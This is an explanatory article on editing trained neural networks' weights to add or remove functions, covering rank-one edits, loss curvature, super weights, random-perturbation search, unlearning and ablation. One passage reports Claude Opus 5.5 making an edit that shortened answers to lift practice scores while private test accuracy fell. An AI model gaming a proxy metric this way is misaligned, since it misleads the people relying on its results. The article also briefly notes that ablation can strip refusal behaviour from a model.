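# Can a trained neural network be deliberately edited to perform a specific new function?

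## What would it mean to give a trained network a new function?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer, and when training stops they determine what the network computes. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that systems like these are "grown more than they are built", unlike ordinary software such as a video game, where a character speaks a line because a person programmed it to.

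The question is whether someone can deliberately change a few of a trained network's weights so that it does one chosen new thing and otherwise behaves as before. Researchers have used formulas to edit networks for years, mostly to correct single facts. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model could inspect another network's weights and rewrite some of them without any training. The paper calls this weight-space programming.

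### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 outputs 6 − 4 = 2. If it receives 3 and 7, the total is 6 − 7 = −1, so it outputs 0. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and their weights form a matrix with one row for each neuron. The numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

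Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel to which every layer adds its output. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

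```
h′     = h  + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)        where MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂
```

Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Its first matrix W₁ maps the vector to a wide row of neurons, σ is the simple function, W₂ maps the result back to the stream's width, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Much of the network's factual recall happens in the MLP blocks. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

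Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to one layer's output reaches all later layers. A local edit can therefore have a large effect, and may also alter behavior it was not meant to change.

Many of the recent editing experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model that is tiny by current standards. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 24 layers and a stream 1,024 numbers wide. According to *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), it has 873 million weights, 752 million of them in the part that handles language.

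Training begins with random weights. The network processes an example, such as a sentence without its last word, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the right answer. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with more examples. No one decides that a certain weight should be 0.31. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

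An editor also can't look up what a given weight is for. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two neurons in a layer swap places, along with their connections, the network computes exactly the same function with its weights in different positions. Two training runs can therefore produce networks that behave similarly but have quite different weights. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten edits that made an image classifier more robust to damaged pictures. When the same numbers were copied into five separately trained classifiers of the same design, the gains almost vanished. Rerunning the programs that had computed the edits, so that each program measured the new network afresh, recovered 83 to 110 percent of the original gain on average. Networks also appear to store more features than they have neurons (superposition),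 so a single weight usually serves several purposes at once.

### The editing problem

Write f for the function that a network with weights W computes. An editor looks for a change ΔW, and the new weights are W′ = W + ΔW. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, state the task for a set U of inputs and a target behaviour h. The edited network f′ should satisfy

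```
f′(x) ≈ h(x)   for every input x in U
f′(x) ≈ f(x)   for every other input
```

under some limit on which weights may change, or on how complicated the change may be. One of their tasks makes this concrete. A classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the editor must make it call pugs cats, by a simple change to one layer, with all other predictions as they were. U is the set of pug photographs and h is the answer "cat". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the language model that did the editing, failed in all four attempts.

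Much of the difficulty comes from the set U and "every other input". Nobody can list all the photographs of pugs, so the editor works from a description or a few examples and hopes the edit works on the rest. There are even more inputs outside U. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's results suggest how much this matters. Astra passed all 15 editing tasks in which the right answer could be determined from the weights alone, but only 23 of the 43 that depended on how the network treats real data that Astra did not have.

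In practice, researchers check the second condition on a sample. Li and colleagues reject any edit to an image classifier that reduces its number of correct answers on 4,000 ordinary pictures by more than 20, which is a stricter test than many. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) write that the field consistently overlooks the damage editing does to a model's general capabilities.

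For many requests, a suitable weight change ΔW certainly exists, because further training finds one. This further training, called fine-tuning, is the standard alternative to direct editing. Developers routinely show a trained network examples of the new behaviour and use the gradient to adjust its weights again. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) explains that both methods alter how a model works internally but arrive at the change differently. Fine-tuning requires examples, feedback or rewards but no theory of the network, whereas a direct edit requires a person or program to work out ΔW.

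### A rank-one edit by hand

The simplest ΔW worth the name is a rank-one edit. It takes two vectors, v and u, and changes a matrix so that inputs pointing along v produce an extra output along u. The change is the outer product of the two: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. With v = (1, 1) and u = (1, 2), a two-by-two case looks like this:

```
W = | 2  0 |    ΔW = | 1  1 |    W′ = | 3  1 |
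    | 0  1 |         | 2  2 |         | 2  3 |
```

| Input | Output with W | Output with W′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 5) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | none |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The input (1, 1) points along v and gets twice u added to its output. The input (1, −1) is perpendicular to v, so its output stays the same, although every entry of the matrix has changed. The input (1, 0) in the last row is the problem. It is neither aligned with v nor perpendicular to it, so it gets half the extra output, whether or not the editor wants that. In a real network, most inputs are like this to some degree.

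An editor can reduce the spillover by tilting v. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat an MLP matrix as a memory that returns a stored value for each key, and derive the edit that makes one key k return a new value while disturbing the others least:

```
W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ
```

Here Λ is the extra output, suitably scaled, and C records how strongly ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia, excites each input direction. Suppose that in the toy example the square of the first input coordinate averages 9, the square of the second averages 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. For k = (1, 1), the new direction C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1). The input (1, 0) now gets only a tenth of the extra output that k gets. The input (0, 1) gets nine tenths, but ordinary text excites that direction much less. The side effect remains, but the formula moves it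 to where it should do the least harm.

A rank-one edit to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix can change more than a million weights, yet it takes only 2,048 numbers to specify. Such an edit doesn't have to be based on an understanding of how the network works. Fine-tuning can also produce rank-one changes, and Meng and colleagues use a gradient search to choose the new value before applying a formula to write it into the matrix, so editing and training overlap somewhat.

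### Specific, deliberate and subtle

An edit is specific if someone states the new behaviour in advance and the edited network then shows it beyond the examples that the editor worked from. Pohl and colleagues list the usual tests for edited facts: the network gives the new answer to the original question (reliability), gives it to rephrasings too (generalizability), and leaves unrelated answers unchanged (locality). In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edited a network to do simple tasks such as naming antonyms or forming past tenses. The edits by Claude Fable 5.1 raised average accuracy from 0.3 to 88.5 percent, about as good as fine-tuning, but they generalized poorly. When the researchers put the same tasks in a question-and-answer wording that the editor had not seen, accuracy fell to 13 percent. Under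 the new wording, a rank-one change found by gradient kept 48 percent, and examples in the prompt, with no edit, kept 89 percent. The edits had installed something closer to a response to one wording of each task than the task in general.

Stating the goal in advance matters because an edit can succeed at something else. When Hennara and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a model to improve its visual mathematics, most of the model's practice answers hit a length limit. Opus built an edit that made answers shorter. Practice scores rose by about four points, but accuracy on a private test fell from 24.8 to 17.1 percent.

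A deliberate edit should also follow from an account of what the weights do. The instructions in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) require edits that "come from understanding the network", which means finding the neurons or directions responsible for a failure and justifying the change with evidence. A better score does not prove that an edit meets this standard, because the editor may have found a helpful change by search, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) observes. *Self-WSP* (2026) tested this possibility by replacing the editor, a language model working on its own weights, with a random sampler. Random search did as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the harder MATH-500, the language model did better with the same budget, though its proposals were only modestly better than random draws. A sound account does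 not guarantee success either. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who have located a mechanism and confirmed that it causes a behaviour may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably through it.

A subtle edit changes few weights and changes little else in the network's behaviour. These are separate conditions, and the first is much easier to report. The best-known edit by Takehi and colleagues changed 131,072 of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights, or 0.016 percent. It was meant to improve mathematics, but it had the large, though welcome, side effect of raising the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent. There is no agreed threshold for "few" (Li and colleagues allow up to 20 percent of a network's weights). A small edit is also not necessarily deliberate, since gradient training can change few weights too. *A Bias in Disguise* describes fine-tuning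 in which as few as 140 weights of the same Qwen model were free to change.

### A ladder of requests

People who ask for a "new function" may be asking for very different things. What mostly separates the requests is how much of the wanted behaviour the network already contains, and so how much the editor has to supply. Geneticists know a similar gap, between knocking out a gene and engineering a complex trait. From the easiest up:

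1. Break the network. Overwriting enough weights with zeros or noise will do it. The editor has no target to hit and nothing to preserve.

2. Remove one behaviour and keep the rest. An example is a chatbot's habit of refusing certain requests. The usual tool is ablation, the removal of a part of the network or of one direction in its activations, and the editor has to find the right one.

3. Clear an obstacle to a latent ability, something the network can already compute but does not show in its normal output. Before the edit by Takehi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B hit its length limit on 93 percent of the MATH-500 problems, mostly because its reasoning went round in loops. A model that never finishes cannot show what it can solve.

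4. Replace a fact. Meng and colleagues make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The content is new, but the machinery for recalling where things are is already there, and the editor supplies one association.

5. Install a new computation out of parts the network has. Li and colleagues worked with a network that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions and had met the word "jump" only on its own. Their program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. With 257 changed weights, accuracy on combinations with "jump" went from 0 to 99.8 percent. The network could already combine commands; it lacked a usable entry for the word.

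6. Install a computation whose parts are missing. Here the editor has to write the working parts as well as connect them. Hennara and colleagues wanted a model that read Arabic handwriting badly to read it well. Opus calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's own best guess would raise the average probability of the right token only from 0.269 to 0.30, and none of its edits supplied the missing skill.

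The wording of a request does not show which of these it is. Hennara and colleagues also set out to improve the reading of English handwriting, which sounds like the Arabic task in another script. The model could already read the lines quite well, but it left out the space that the reference transcripts put before each punctuation mark. A rank-one edit taught it to add the spaces, which cut the word error rate by about 40 percent.

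## Why is it easier to break a function than to build one?

Breaking a function is easier than building one partly because a single faulty part can be enough to break it. Suppose a computation runs through a chain of 20 parts, say one neuron in each of 20 successive layers, and gives the right output only if all 20 work. Someone can break it by spoiling any one part, but to build it they have to get all 20 right.

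If a builder gets each part of a 20-part chain right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability p²⁰. At p = 0.9, the chain works in about 12 percent of attempts. At p = 0.5, the chance is about one in a million. For the chain to work half the time, p must be about 0.966.

If a function depends on a chain of 20 parts, each with ten possible settings of which only one works, a builder who can test only the finished chain may have to try most of the 10²⁰ combinations. A builder who can test each part separately needs at most 200 trials. Gradient training is powerful largely because it gets similar partial feedback. The loss falls a little whenever some weights improve, long before the whole computation works.

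The argument also assumes that no part has a backup. If random damage disables each part with probability 0.1, a chain of 20 parts still works 12 percent of the time. Giving every part an independent backup raises that to 82 percent. Trained networks do contain some backups, so counting parts overstates how fragile they are.

### The cost of a small change

Weights aren't simply right or wrong. They vary continuously, and calculus gives a better estimate of what a small change costs. If L is the loss and δ is a list of small changes, one for each weight, then

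```
L(W + δ) ≈ L(W) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ
```

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum, the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Any small change δ therefore leaves the loss unchanged or raises it, by about ½ δᵀHδ.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.00005. If the change δ is random, with mean zero and variance σ² for each weight, the cross terms cancel on average and the expected increase in loss is ½σ² tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. With σ = 0.1, the expected increase is 0.50005, nearly all of it from the first weight.

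*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives that the average damage from a random change of fixed length depends on the average curvature, tr(H)/n for n weights. Someone who wants to do damage can instead choose the direction with the highest curvature. If 100 out of a million directions had curvature 100 and the rest had curvature 0.001, the average would be 0.011, so the worst change would do about 9,000 times as much damage as a typical random change of the same length. *CurvZO* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, describes the curvature of real language models as very uneven, with a tiny subset of high-curvature weights.

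The second-order argument applies to the loss that training has already minimized. A new function has its own loss, whose gradient at the trained weights is usually not zero. A small step can therefore improve the new function in proportion to the step's length, while the damage to the old functions grows with the square of the length. Halving the step keeps half the gain but only a quarter of the damage. So the argument doesn't rule out adding a function with little damage to the old ones, but the step's direction matters a great deal. A random step typically changes the new loss by only 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, where n is the number of weights, and it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. For the 752 million language weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, √n is about 27,000. Fine-tuning uses the gradient to find a good direction, but someone editing without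 a gradient has to find one from knowledge of the network.

### Fisher's geometric model

The same problem arises in evolutionary biology. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random mutation is to improve an organism. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) describe his model in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. An organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. The environment determines a single best point, and fitness falls as the distance d from that point grows. A mutation is a step of length r in a random direction.

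The answer follows from school geometry. If θ is the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum, the squared distance after the step is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ. The step helps only if cos θ is larger than r/2d. In a space of many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, and cos θ follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that the step helps is therefore about

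```
P ≈ 1 − Φ( r√n / 2d )
```

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, the number of dimensions decides nearly everything:

| Dimensions (n) | Chance that the step helps |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10⁵⁴⁵ |

Shorter steps are more likely to succeed, with a probability that approaches but never exceeds one half, but they gain less when they do. Nichol and colleagues recount that the geneticist Motoo Kimura weighed these two effects and concluded that mutations of intermediate size are the most likely to drive adaptation.

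Fisher's model is closely related to the second-order argument. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* measures fitness as minus half the squared distance from the optimum, so the average mutation lowers fitness by r²/2. The second-order formula gives the same average increase in loss if every curvature equals 1. Fisher's organism is in effect a network some distance from the minimum of a loss that curves equally in every direction.

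That roundness is one of several strong assumptions. The model has a single optimum. Every mutation can affect all the traits at once, with all directions equally likely, and a shift of a given size does the same harm whichever trait it affects. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* adds the assumption that a given mutation has the same effect in every organism, regardless of the organism's other mutations. Biologists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *The geometry and genetics of hybridization* allows each trait its own strength of selection. Nichol and colleagues also report that adaptation slows down less with complexity if the organism is modular, so that a mutation affects only some of its traits. Applying the original model to a neural network, with weights in place of traits, means making all of its assumptions about the weights.

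### One weight in billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to write text. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing.

Apple's summary of its researchers' work, *The Super Weight*, locates one such weight in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. It is in row 3,968, column 7,003 of the MLP's output matrix (W₂) in layer 2. This weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers at constant size, whatever the prompt. The activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words become too likely relative to meaningful ones. Deleting thousands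 of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, did only slight harm.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 60.6 to 27.0 percent, where guessing gives about 25. The larger OLMo-7B became just as bad at predicting text but still answered 60.5 percent of the questions correctly, down from 73.3, so picking the likeliest of four given answers is evidently easier than writing text.

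In five other models Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights, and nothing measurable happened. They conclude that the effect is not universal. The test doesn't quite support that, because they located these weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations. The five models may have super weights somewhere else. The second-order formula suggests why size is a poor guide: deleting weight wᵢ means changing it by −wᵢ, at a cost of about ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². A large weight costs little to remove if the loss hardly curves along it. (Removing a super weight is too drastic for the formula to predict the actual damage.)

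Other researchers have found a similar concentration. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin et al. (2026) ranked neurons and switched them off one after another until perplexity rose sharply. Disabling three to ten neurons was enough to destroy a model's language ability, and nearly all the critical neurons were in the same type of MLP matrix as the super weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many specialized blocks, depend heavily on a very small number of those blocks.

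The weights that most easily break a network when changed may also be among the worst places to add a function. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 positions they ranked highest and froze everything else. Accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped to about 25 percent in both OLMo models. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 60.65 to 64.18 percent. The random control is a single run on one model, so the small gain may not mean much, but luck is unlikely to explain the contrast with the collapse. They attribute the collapse to far higher curvature at the super weights, which makes changes that would be modest elsewhere highly disruptive.

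### Slack in the other weights

Most weights matter far less than super weights. *Cherry on Top*, a study of how to store models in less memory, found that a small subset of weights strongly influences performance while most have hardly any effect. Engineers use this to shrink models by pruning, which means deleting weights or whole layers that contribute little. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing 30 to 50 percent of a language model's weights, with no retraining, did little harm, but performance collapsed past a sharp threshold. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed whole layers and retrained the rest of the model to turn texts into vectors. The training loss barely rose until 30 to 40 percent of the model was gone.

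Adding noise to all the weights at once has a similar result. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took three models of seven to eight billion weights, shifted the weights in random directions, and tested the models' general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed beyond it. The harmless region was wider in larger models. Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the worst direction, with steps of the same length as the random ones. Along that direction, every ability disappeared at the smallest distance they tried.

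The floor of this basin is flat partly because Chen and colleagues scored each test answer as right or wrong, so a model could become less confident without losing a point. When they used the probabilities the model assigns instead, the landscape was smooth, as expected from the second-order formula.

Most small random changes to a large network have almost no effect. Breaking the network deliberately is easy, because it is enough to change one vital weight or to shift the weights in one direction that makes the loss rise steeply. A gradient or a spike in the activations shows where to make the change.

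### Random changes that help

A flat basin explains why random changes do little harm, but not why they would help. By Fisher's formula, a random change of any noticeable size has almost no chance of helping a model with billions of weights. Yet Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found many that did. They added random noise of about 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models and tested each altered copy on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). In the smallest model, with half a billion weights, none of the altered copies equalled the original on GSM8K, and 8 percent did on Countdown. In the largest, with 32 billion, 64 percent equalled or beat the original on GSM8K and 60 percent on Countdown.

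Those last figures are less impressive than they sound, because noise that only changed which borderline questions a model got right would leave its score unchanged or higher about half the time. The stronger evidence is that the share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five points, also rose steadily with model size.

The assumption of Fisher's that fails here is that every dimension matters equally. For a loss with uneven curvature, the same reasoning as before gives

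```
P ≈ 1 − Φ( σ tr(H) / 2|g| )
```

where g and H now belong to the loss of the new task and |g| is the length of the gradient. A flat direction adds nothing to the trace, so it does no harm however many such directions there are. Take a million weights and a random step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum. If all the directions curve equally, the chance of improvement is the hopeless 1 in 10⁵⁴⁵ from the table. If only 100 directions curve and the rest are flat, it is 0.498. Even a step ten times as long as the distance to the optimum then helps 31 percent of the time, because nearly all of that length goes in directions that make no difference.

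*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) provides independent evidence that few dimensions matter in fine-tuning. It showed that training within a small random slice of the weight space can work as well as training in all of it. As Subramanian and colleagues describe that work, adjusting 200 numbers was enough to get 90 percent of the benefit of full fine-tuning on a test of recognizing paraphrases.

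It is also doubtful that there is a single optimum. Gan and Isola found that the changes which helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and they describe a pretrained model as a "jack of all trades" surrounded by specialists. To find out why, they trained a small network to continue simple curves. Without pretraining, no network with nearby weights continued a straight line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, steps and lines, many did. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already so good at them that adding noise to its weights could not improve it. Nearby weights that improved the network appeared only when it had learned a variety of curves and was a compromise among them.

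Repeated rounds of noise and selection can improve a model much more than a single round. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 noisy copies of a model, scored each on the task, and moved the weights towards the noise that scored above average and away from the rest. They then repeated the process from the new weights. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on Countdown from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while GRPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, reached 32.5 percent. Earlier researchers had needed 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the small number of curved directions as part of the reason so few copies are enough.

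### Selection without design

Gan and Isola turned their observation into a method, RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 examples of the task, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among their outputs. It mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods in accuracy. But much of the gain seems to have little to do with finding better weights.

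Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then left the weights alone. Just before a language model picks a token, it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues gave each copy a fixed random bonus or penalty for every token, kept the 50 copies that did best on the examples, and let them vote. They also tried a plain vote among 50 sampled answers from the unchanged model, with no selection at all. The percentages are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

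| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Weights of the selected noisy copies averaged into one network | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Vote of 50 copies with noisy weights (RandOpt) | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Vote of 50 copies with noisy token scores | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
| Vote of 50 sampled answers, unchanged model | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |

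Most of the improvement on these tests comes from generating varied answers and taking a vote. Selecting good copies mattered more on weaker models. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains can be explained without useful networks lying near the pretrained one, though such networks may still exist. The second row matters most for editing because it is the only one that tests a single network with changed weights, and it shows almost no gain. Gan and Isola did get most of the vote's benefit into one network, but only by fine-tuning it on the selected copies' answers. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the vote.

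The gains also come partly from better formatting. When Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.0 points came from questions the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had previously got wrong. The second gain is a real improvement, though it may still be mostly latent ability, and Gan and Isola leave open how far random guessing can take a model beyond what it can already do. This makes it less surprising that random search matched the language-model editor on GSM8K in *Self-WSP*.

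Even a real improvement found this way is not a deliberate edit, because the search does not show what changed or why. The score that guides the search also measures only performance on the task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies change far more weights than GRPO does, and by much larger amounts, and that accuracy on earlier tasks declines as the weights change.

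Selection also supplies little information. Choosing the best of 5,000 random changes supplies about 12 bits, the equivalent of 12 yes-or-no answers, while specifying the chain of 20 parts with ten settings each takes 66 bits. A single round of sampling can therefore find a complicated function only if such functions are already common near the starting point, and pretraining makes them common there. When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on networks with no pretraining, its accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every network size they tried.

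## Can one behaviour be found and removed without harming the rest?

Zeroing two weights leaves OLMo-1B unable to write sensible text, so it also stops the model from giving out any phone number it has memorized. Nobody would call that removing the phone numbers. A clean removal gets rid of one behaviour, however a user words the request, and leaves the model's other abilities as they were. (Clean removals aren't always desirable, since edits can also weaken behaviour that came from safety training.)

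Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget chosen material, usually by further gradient training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained language models to memorize email addresses and other personal details of invented people. They then tried four methods of removing some details while keeping others. These are the results for email addresses in a model with seven billion weights, where MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam:

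| Method | Share of tokens in answers about "forgotten" addresses that are still correct (%) | Probability of the details to keep (%) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 99.9 | −1.5 |

AlphaEdit, which is derived from Meng and colleagues' rank-one formula, left general knowledge alone but damaged the details it should have kept, and the model still got more than a third of the unwanted tokens right. SimNPO reduced that share to a tenth, but the model's exam score fell by almost 29 points. MemFlex would pass a check of whether the addresses were gone, but the model also gave almost no probability to the details it was supposed to remember. Only OracleGrad did well on every measure, and it relied on Boglioni and colleagues specifying which weights held the addresses.

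### Features that share neurons

A likely reason for the damage is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one with far fewer connections per neuron.

A layer with only two neurons can represent three topics, provided that most texts are about one topic at a time. For example, training might give chess the activations (1, 0), cookery (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers get a reading for each topic by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that topic's direction, adding the results, and counting negative totals as zero. A text about cookery then gives a reading of 1 for cookery and 0 for chess and law.

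Cookery and law share the second neuron, where one has a positive value and the other a negative value. An editor who deletes that neuron to get rid of cookery turns both topics into (−0.5, 0). Both readings drop to 0.25, and later layers can no longer tell a recipe from a contract. The editor has damaged law as badly as cookery and removed neither. Subtracting the cookery direction itself, and leaving both neurons in place, works better:

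| Topic of the text | Reading before | After deleting neuron 2 | After removing the cookery direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cookery | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Law | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The removal still weakens other features whose directions overlap with the removed one. If f is a feature's direction and r the removed direction, both of length 1, the feature's reading falls from 1 to 1 − (f·r)². In the example, f·r is −0.5, so chess and law each lose a quarter of their reading. Overlaps can be much smaller in a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, which has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. An overlap of 0.1 lowers a feature's reading by only 1 percent, though a removal may affect thousands of features at once.

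Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether overlap makes removal more harmful. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside the weights of one of the 32 attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only these weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles without using them. This part ranged from none of the training steps to all of them, depending on the model. The longer it lasted, the further apart the model's final activations were for biology and other subjects.

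Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from all six models to the same degree. Under two of three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on unrelated subjects as the ordinarily trained model. Under the third, the ordinary model lost 1.3 times as much as the best-separated models, but the error margins overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the separation, though the data and unlearning methods were the same for every model. Performance fell more in neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry than in distant ones.

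### Ablating a neuron or a direction

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero for every input. An editor can make this permanent by zeroing the neuron's column in W₂, the MLP block's output matrix. But zero may be a very unusual value for that neuron. If its activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, it carries almost no information about the input, but the later layers have learned to work with a constant activation of about 5. Setting it to zero may therefore do great harm, even if the neuron has no important function.

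Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over ordinary text, here 5. To do this in the weights, one zeroes the column and adds five times its old values to the constant b₂. This removes the harm, along with the small variation from 4.9 to 5.1. Some researchers prefer resample ablation, which inserts the activation from a different, randomly chosen prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention, so two people who ablate the same component can measure quite different effects.

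If features are directions that run across many neurons, it makes more sense to remove a direction. Directional ablation takes a vector r of length 1 and deletes it from everything that a matrix W writes:

```
W′ = W − r rᵀW
```

Let y = Wx be the matrix's old output for an input x. The number rᵀy measures how far y points along r, and the new output is y − (rᵀy) r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (3, 1), rᵀy is 2.6 and the new output is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r. This is a rank-one edit, with u = −r and v = Wᵀr. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so removing r from the stream requires changing every matrix that writes to it, because otherwise a later layer can add a component along r again.

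The formula removes everything along r, including the parts of other features that lie in that direction. Flovik (2025) notes in *SALVE* that after an earlier method that also projects information out, the model often needs fine-tuning to recover its performance.

### Sparse autoencoders

The formula for directional ablation doesn't specify which direction r to remove. One way to find candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. A penalty for using many directions at once encourages each to specialize. The training doesn't specify what the directions should represent, so someone has to work that out afterwards for each one.

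Flovik trained one on the final activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier, after fine-tuning the classifier on ten classes that included churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. A single dictionary direction dominated for most classes. SALVE suppresses a direction by shrinking weights in the classifier's last layer:

```
w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)
```

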